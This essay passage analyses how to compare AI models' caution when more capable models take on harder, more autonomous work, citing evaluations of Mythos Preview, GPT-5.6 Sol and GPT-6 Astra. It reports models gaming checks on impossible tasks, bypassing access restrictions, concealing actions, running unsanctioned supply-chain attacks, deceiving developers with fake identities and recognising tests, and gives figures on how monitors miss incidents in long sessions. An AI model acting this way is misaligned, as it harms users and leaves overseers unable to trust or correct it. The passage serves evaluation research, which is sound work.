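The analogy leaves out that an experienced guide is safer than a novice on any given climb partly because she climbs better, and not only because she is more careful. Her work is more dangerous overall than the novice's only if her climbs are hard enough to outweigh both her skill and her caution. This can happen, as in the example where 80 of the expert's 100 tasks were hard, but it takes a bigger difference in difficulty than the analogy suggests.

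The effect on total harm also depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have done the hard tasks, as it did with the hospital that trained its surgeons. A more capable AI model can take over some hard tasks from weaker models and make others practical to attempt for the first time.

A guide can also refuse a climb, but an AI model largely does the tasks its users give it, so the users often decide which tasks are too risky. If users become less careful as a model becomes more reliable, its work can get riskier even if the model is as cautious as before.

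### More harm on the same tasks

Anthropic gives three reasons why Mythos Preview's greater capabilities raise its risk. First, a more capable model can do more damage if it misunderstands a request or acts on aims its developers didn't intend. This is a particular concern here because Mythos Preview is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Second, a more capable model often works in ways that ordinary users find less intuitive, so they catch less when they check its work casually. Third, because it can do more by itself, people have an incentive to give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and to watch it less closely.

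Only greater autonomy concerns the work people give the model. The potential for damage concerns the stakes, and the unfamiliar methods concern oversight. A model could therefore become more dangerous while doing the same tasks as before.

In the earlier examples, skill always made failure less likely on a given task. This makes sense for a surgeon losing a patient or a climber falling, but not always for an agent that tries to get round a security restriction, because greater skill makes it more likely to succeed at something it shouldn't have attempted. The following figures are invented, and both models do the same 10,000 tasks.

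| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless attempts | 10 | 4 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 50% |
| Incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Average damage per incident | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Total damage | 1 unit | 6 units |

The newer model makes 60% fewer reckless attempts than the older one, but causes twice as many incidents and six times as much damage. Which model seems preferable therefore depends on whether one counts attempts or damage. Neither comparison needs adjusting for task difficulty, because the tasks are identical.

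Anthropic reports that during training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five succeeded. Comparing this success rate with that of older models would help show how much of any increase in incidents came from greater ability rather than greater recklessness.

Greater autonomy can make an AI agent riskier without making its task harder. A user who leaves a model to do a routine job overnight removes the person most likely to stop a mistake. If the user also gives it access to more of the company's systems, a mistake can do more damage. The climbing guide analogy groups both changes with difficulty, but closer supervision would help with the first and narrower access with the second.

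Difficulty did play some part in the incidents Anthropic observed, which generally happened when the model was trying to finish a difficult task. It most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked access it needed or a technical fault blocked its work. If harder tasks bring more of these obstacles, they will also bring more opportunities for reckless behaviour. These patterns are the best evidence in the system card for the part of the analogy about harder climbs.

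### More autonomy and less supervision

The analogy also assumes that people gave the model more demanding work because it was better. Anthropic says this happened among its own staff, who found Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models and "accordingly" came to use it broadly, often with more powerful tools and less frequent human involvement. In the terms used for surgeons, the change in the work was a mediator, because the model's skill partly caused it.

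Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the dangers of the model acting against its developers' intentions, describes how staff used the model more autonomously than any earlier one, for work including research, security and training other models. It could do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with complete reliability. Staff occasionally gave it fairly sensitive access, but it could not manage who had access to what.

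Anthropic says its staff still usually review what the model produces, even after tasks lasting hours or a day, because they know it makes mistakes such as overstating research results and writing insecure code. People also review most of the important code before it becomes part of shared systems. So the model's greater autonomy during a task didn't always mean that nobody checked the result, although a later review can't undo every kind of damage.

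These descriptions are useful evidence that delegation increases with capability, but they come from one company whose staff build the model and have strong reasons to try it on ambitious work. They also don't show how much of the increase the model caused. Anthropic had recently added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, its AI programming tool, with automatic checks that block some risky actions. If that made staff more comfortable leaving an agent alone, they might have given Opus 4.6, the previous model, more autonomy too, and some of the increase would be due to the improved tool rather than the new model.

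### A few dozen incidents

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview. While trying to complete tasks, the model bypassed access restrictions, exposed internal material or disrupted other people's work. In rare cases, it appeared to conceal what it had done. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to do what users asked by unacceptable means, rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

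Anthropic says, however, that all the versions it had used appeared to pose less risk than recent models such as Opus 4.6 on every assessment designed to isolate the model's tendencies and decisions. It attributes the risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they make possible, not to worse alignment. "Every" seems too strong, because early versions did worse than Opus 4.6 in two outside tests, one set in a competitive business and the other in a research project where sabotage had already begun. But both situations were artificial and aren't good evidence about ordinary work.

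A few dozen incidents is a raw count, and staff may have given Mythos Preview many more tasks than Opus 4.6. They may also have found a larger share of the new model's incidents, because Anthropic reports that its monitoring improved after Opus 4.6 came out.

The number of incidents found also depends on how many reports people can read. Automated monitors flag about 1% of the internal activity they check, a second stage discards most of the flags, and about 30 summaries a week from one of the monitors reach a researcher. The monitors flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it screened mainly for the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

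Anthropic reports that its monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can require hundreds of them, so these figures are not risks per attempt like those used for operations or climbs.

The difference between the rate per completion and the rate per task matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model had a 0.01% chance of trying to get round a restriction in each completion. It would try at least once in about 0.5% of tasks with 50 completions and about 5% of tasks with 500. If users moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the rate per task would rise about tenfold, while the rate per completion would stay the same.

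Long tasks may also be harder to monitor. In a test by Anthropic, its current monitor caught 87% of a set of difficult examples. It caught 63% when researchers put a very long stretch of harmless activity before each example, and 32% when they also put one after it. The 32% is probably too pessimistic, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long session. On another set of examples, which included real incidents, it caught 87% after twice as much harmless activity. But if the monitor misses more incidents in long sessions, the recorded rates will make the most autonomous work look safer than it is.

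### Whether harder work outweighed greater caution

Anthropic's claim that harder work can more than cancel out greater caution is easy to accept, but the monitoring rates Anthropic gives do not show whether this happened with Mythos Preview. Those rates are averages over all completions and do not separate supervised tasks from autonomous ones, or easy tasks from hard ones. We would need both models' incident rates for each kind of task, along with the share of each kind in each model's work.

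An invented example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose autonomous tasks produce ten times as many incidents per task as supervised ones for either model, and 10% of Opus 4.6's tasks are autonomous. If Mythos Preview had half of Opus 4.6's incident rate on each kind of task, it would have more incidents per task overall only if more than 31% of its tasks were autonomous. With a tenth of Opus 4.6's rate on each kind, it would have fewer even if all its tasks were autonomous.

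Without such figures, the analogy can be used to explain almost any safety record, since a developer can attribute a rise in incidents to harder work and a fall to better alignment. Wilde's theory of target risk had the same weakness. Anthropic is in a better position than Wilde was because it keeps records of much of what its agents do, and it could classify the tasks by difficulty and autonomy before looking at which ones went wrong.

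The setting of the incidents gives the analogy some support. Anthropic says the long sessions on networked computers in which this behaviour occurs are hard to imitate in its automated tests. A team also spent 24 hours testing the first version before staff received it for agentic work, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. We would expect this if the work itself contributed to the incidents, but also if the behaviour were simply rare, since a day of tests would miss most rare behaviour even if the tasks were identical.

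### The effect of later training

Nearly all the incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. According to Anthropic, these versions came before some of its most effective training changes, including several aimed at this behaviour. This suggests that the early versions were not yet trained well enough, which is a simpler explanation than the guide analogy.

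Later training could explain why the final version had fewer incidents than the early ones. It can't by itself explain why the early versions would have caused more trouble than Opus 4.6, because Anthropic says even they were less prone to unwanted actions than that model. If the early versions really did cause more trouble per task, greater ability or more demanding work is a better explanation.

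The final version may also have had less time in which incidents could occur. Staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, and the system card came out six weeks later. Suppose the final version was in use for only the last of those weeks, and staff used the model equally throughout. If there were 36 incidents and the training had made no difference, we would expect about six with the final version. One or none would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the training probably helped. But if five of the incidents were severe, there would be a 40% chance that all five happened in the earlier weeks even if the training had made no difference, so the absence of severe incidents in the final version would be weak evidence of improvement.

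Anthropic changed other things in the meantime. For example, after the model exposed confidential information by using services that create public web pages, Anthropic added automatic safeguards against this. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from such safeguards rather than from better behaviour by the model.

The training did not remove the behaviour completely, either. Anthropic says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. Staff most often reported that it persisted with a task when it should have waited for a person, much like a climber who doesn't turn back when conditions worsen. Whether a model stops at an obstacle is a sign of its caution, but skill can easily distort that sign because a more able model can get further past the obstacle.

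### What the risk rating measures

Anthropic rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will act in ways that make a major disaster more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

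The rating combines judgements of how likely the model is to attempt such an action and how likely the attempt is to get past monitoring and security. Most of the incidents are only indirectly relevant to the rating. Anthropic doesn't think they reflect a desire to cause harm, but considers it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case could have the same effect as a deliberate attempt. For example, a model that got round a security measure to finish a task might leave a permanent weakness behind.

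Uncertainty also affects the rating. While in use, none of Anthropic's earlier models had shown signs of consistently pursuing dangerous goals, which was some evidence that a similar new model wouldn't either. But Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight. Similarly, if a climbing guide's ability improved greatly over one winter, her old record would be weaker evidence of how she would behave on the routes she could now reach. Her company might reasonably raise its estimate of the risk even if she had become more careful and had not yet led a harder climb.

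While developing the model, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It doesn't believe these errors pose a significant danger with this model, but says the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable ones.

Anthropic concludes that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier, so safety measures have to improve faster just to keep the risk low. This follows if developers and users keep giving better models more freedom and access, but they could also give them less. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because it can carry out cyberattacks, and urged the outside organisations using it to keep it away from settings where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. If they follow that advice, the model will do less harm, but its record will look better partly because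 its work is safer, as Autopilot's did on the motorway.

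## Testing AI agents on the same tasks

A hospital can't have two surgeons perform the same operation on the same patient, so researchers compare surgeons who treat similar patients. AI developers can give two models the same task, with the same files and instructions, and repeat it hundreds of times. This removes every difference in case mix, including unrecorded ones. The comparison still doesn't separate a model's skill from its caution, because a more capable model gets stuck less often on the same task and is more likely to succeed at things it shouldn't have tried.

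### Invented tasks and replayed ones

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it can do. Anthropic built one for Mythos Preview in which the model is partway through a job that is hard to finish without side effects, is short of time, and can't ask a person for help. Another AI model makes up the result of each command, so nothing real can break. A run fails if the model does something destructive without permission or gives up before looking properly for a safe way to finish. Without the second condition, a model that refused every task would get a perfect score, like the timid climber with no accidents. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%, a better result than any earlier Anthropic model's.

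Developers can also replay real requests. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic ran it on a week of prompts that staff had given to earlier coding agents, and monitored what it did. A replayed prompt keeps whatever made the original task hard, even if nobody noticed it at the time. An analyst comparing surgeons can't hold a patient's frailty constant in this way.

A replay becomes less faithful as it goes on, because the recording contains a person's answers to the old model. If the new model asks a different question or edits a different file, those answers no longer fit, and the tester has to invent the rest of the session.

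Anthropic avoided this in another test by replaying only one step. Its researchers found coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action, had both models produce the next step, and used an AI judge to decide whether that step was destructive.

Sessions chosen because Opus 4.6 went wrong are unfair to that model, since they brought out its particular weaknesses, so it makes sense to use sessions from both models, as Anthropic did. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively in both sets, but how much less depended heavily on the set. The comparison may still favour Mythos Preview slightly, because some of its sessions came from early versions whose mistakes later training had tried to correct.

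Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though every session had originally ended in a destructive action. So a single replay of a dangerous session can easily go well by luck. Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one task in 10,000, a replay of 5,000 tasks has a 61% chance of missing it.

The biggest limitation of a replay is that people chose the prompts for an older model. They probably avoided tasks they thought it would fail, and they will give the new model harder ones. A replay can therefore estimate the like-for-like risk on the old tasks, but not the net risk of using the new model.

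### When an agent gets stuck

As the incidents with Mythos Preview suggested, agents often take shortcuts because they can't finish a task properly. On the same tasks, a more capable model has fewer occasions to take them. For example, an old model might get stuck on 40% of its tasks and cut corners on 10% of those, while a new model might get stuck on only 5% of the same tasks but cut corners on 20% of those.

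| | Tasks that leave it stuck | Cuts corners when stuck | Tasks with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| New model, same tasks | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| New model, harder tasks | 40% | 20% | 8% |

In a same-task comparison, the new model looks more cautious because it misbehaves a quarter as often as the old one, even though it is twice as likely to cut corners when stuck. When its tasks are hard enough that it gets stuck on 40% of them, it misbehaves on 8%, twice the old model's rate in the same-task comparison.

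The work doesn't have to become that hard for the advantage to disappear. The new model's misbehavior rate reaches the old model's 4% when the new model is stuck on 20% of its tasks. On the log-odds scale, the new model is about 2.5 units more skilled than the old one, and tasks 1.6 units harder would bring it to that point. So if *b*, the rise in difficulty for each unit of skill, exceeds about 0.6, the new model would misbehave more often than the old one did.

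This doesn't mean that a company should go back to the old model, because which model is safer on the same tasks depends on how hard those tasks are. On the harder tasks, the old model would get stuck about 89% of the time and misbehave 8.9% of the time, slightly more often than the new one. But on tasks that neither model can do, the old model would misbehave 10% of the time and the new one 20%.

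### Tasks that no model can finish

One way to make every model equally stuck is to set tasks that none can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the automated checks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, but the altered check required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the checks alone and report any that seemed wrong. A program could pass only by breaking the instructions, so the researchers used the pass rate as the cheating rate.

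GPT-5, the most capable model the researchers tested, cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when they altered a single check, and on 54% when they instead added a check that contradicted an existing one. More capable models generally cheated more, but there were exceptions. On the tasks with a single altered check, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70% of the time, while the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated 54% and 48% of the time.

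Cheating rates depended heavily on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming problems with a single altered check. On another set of short problems, with contradictory checks, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest instructions. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%, a large difference that a test using only the loose wording would have missed.

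Repeated failure made cheating somewhat more common. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several answers and told them which checks had failed, the average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Giving the models an approved way to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

Impossible tasks solve the problem of models getting stuck at different rates, but ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating. A model that tried to fool the checks and failed would count as honest. Hiding the checks cut successful cheating almost to zero, probably because cheating became much harder rather than because the models became more honest.

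In 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview cheated slightly less than all its earlier models on a set of impossible programming tasks, whether or not it was told not to cheat. This is better evidence of caution than a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks, which a model can achieve just by being skilled enough to finish them. But the test only covered programming shortcuts, and a model might behave differently when a security restriction is in the way.

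In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

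Most difficult work isn't impossible, so a tester could instead match difficulty to each model's ability. The tester would choose tasks that the model fails 40% of the time when it can't cheat, then give it the chance to cheat. The models would be doing different tasks, but they would get stuck about equally often.

### Attempts to cheat in AISI's tests

AISI measured attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, whether or not it worked. These tests ask a model to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set limits. An automated monitor then checks whether the model went outside those limits. The news site The Decoder gives the rates:

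| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the gaps between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

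AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a lot. That is probably right, but more capable models could still be more likely to cheat when stuck, even if the rate of cheating per run stays flat. Suppose GPT-5.4 was stuck in 40% of its runs and the more capable Sol in 20%, and that both cheated only when stuck. GPT-5.4 would then have cheated in 35% of the runs where it was stuck, and Sol in 63%. To rule this out, we would need to separate each model's attempts by whether it could have solved the task honestly.

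The rates also include only the attempts that the monitor caught, so AISI treats them as minimums. Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable alternative, because they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. If more capable models were better at hiding what they did, their measured rate could fall even if their behaviour didn't improve.

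### One model with three scores

To match task difficulty to ability, a tester must first measure each model's ability, and cheating can distort that measurement too. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

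The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate for Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. The highest is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks.

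Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it may have been unable to do. Excluding those attempts may also overrate the model, because if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier. For Sol, excluding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

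METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. The uncertainty matters for comparing caution because a tester who believed the 270-hour figure would give Sol much harder tasks than one who believed the 11-hour figure. On the harder tasks, Sol would get stuck more often and probably cheat more.

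### Trying and succeeding

A more capable model can do more harm because more of its attempts succeed. The chance of completed harm is the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, an older and a newer model might each try to get past a security barrier on 20% of tasks. If the older one succeeds in 25% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, the older one gets through on 5% of tasks and the newer one on 18%.

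*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from simulations that AISI ran before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article gives no separate rate for attempted attacks.

Astra completed 4.6 times as many attacks as Sol, but it may not have tried 4.6 times as often, because completions also depend on how often attempts succeed. If both had tried in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would give the same ratio. If Astra's attempts were twice as likely to succeed as Sol's, it would have had to try about 2.3 times as often. Sol could even have been the more reckless agent, if it tried in 60% of runs and nearly always failed.

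The two models' abilities do differ greatly. In another AISI test, which involved taking control of a well-protected simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, so both models might do worse against a real security team. The gap also depends on difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, found that Astra did much better than Sol on easy, medium and hard security challenges, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

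There is some evidence that Astra also tried more often. AISI says Astra carried out unsanctioned activities, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than the older models. A model can do some of these things without completing an attack, so the higher rate could reflect more attempts. But a more capable model may also get further into an attack before it fails, and so do more of these things per attempt.

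Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which would normally suggest caution, and the two older models never did. But Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models may also have had fewer chances to ask, if they seldom got close to carrying out an attack.

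OpenAI's tests seem to show the opposite. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If Sol did the same number of tasks, the difference is too large to be chance. The flagged actions included using a login credential to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard on live software.

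The two results may both be correct, but they don't show which model is more cautious. On OpenAI's tasks, Astra may have had fewer flags partly because it could finish more of the work properly and had less reason to take shortcuts. In AISI's simulation, it may have completed more attacks because it was better at them. The settings also differed, because AISI looked for failures similar to earlier incidents and switched off the automated filters meant to block this kind of activity. To compare the models' caution, we would need to put them in the same setting and count how often each one tried a shortcut or an attack when it got stuck.

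The most important figure depends on who is using it. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model needs the rate of attempts, because retraining has to change that rate. A company deciding whether to let the model use its network needs the rate of completed harm with its own defences in place. Better defences could reduce completed harm to almost nothing even if the model attempted it as often as before.

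### Models that suspect a test

A same-task comparison also assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models, so we can't tell whether this is becoming more common.

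If suspicion were unrelated to temptation, the results would still be of some use even with models suspecting a test in 29% of tasks. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of tasks when it thought they were real, and never when it suspected a test. Its measured rate would be 0.71%, so the true rate would be about 1.4 times as high. But scenarios that strongly tempt a model to misbehave may also look more like tests. If suspicion were concentrated in those scenarios, the test could miss most of the misbehaviour.

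Counting only the times a model mentions a possible test would miss some suspicion. In an outside test of whether Mythos Preview would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of runs, while Opus 4.6 never did. But when the testers asked the models to tell real sessions from imitations made with testing software, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. Opus 4.6 could evidently recognise many tests without mentioning them.

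Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that thinks a network is simulated might attack it more readily because nobody would be harmed, or might hold back because it expects someone to be watching. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic also struggles to simulate, in its automated audits, the long sessions in which Mythos Preview caused most concern. Giving more staff access to the model during the 24 hours of testing before its internal release would have exposed it to more varied work, but the purpose of that period was to restrict access. Anthropic plans to run more tests inside the software its agents normally use.

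OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

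### What developers should report

A developer comparing two models should report results on the same tasks and on tasks whose difficulty is set for each model so that both get stuck equally often. Both sets of results should count attempts to cut corners separately from attempts that cause harm. In the earlier example, 25% of the old model's attempts might cause harm, compared with 90% of the new model's.

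| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, same tasks | 4% | 1% |
| Completed harm, same tasks | 1% | 0.9% |
| Attempts, each stuck on 40% of tasks | 4% | 8% |
| Completed harm, each stuck on 40% of tasks | 1% | 7.2% |

On the same tasks, the new model does almost as much harm as the old one because its attempts succeed more often, although the first row alone makes it look four times as safe. On tasks where it gets stuck as often as the old model did, it does about seven times as much harm.

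The developer should also say how it treated cheating when it measured each model's success rate, since this choice changed Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. It should describe the instructions and say whether the model could stop and ask for help, because either can change how often a model cheats.

Test results then need checking against incidents in real use, where sessions last as long as users make them. The developer should report the number of tasks and the incidents per task separately for easy and hard work, low and high stakes, and closely supervised and autonomous sessions. It could also record the share of tasks on which its agents get stuck. In the example, if that share rose from 5% to 20%, the new model would attempt shortcuts as often as the old one did, and more of those attempts would cause harm.
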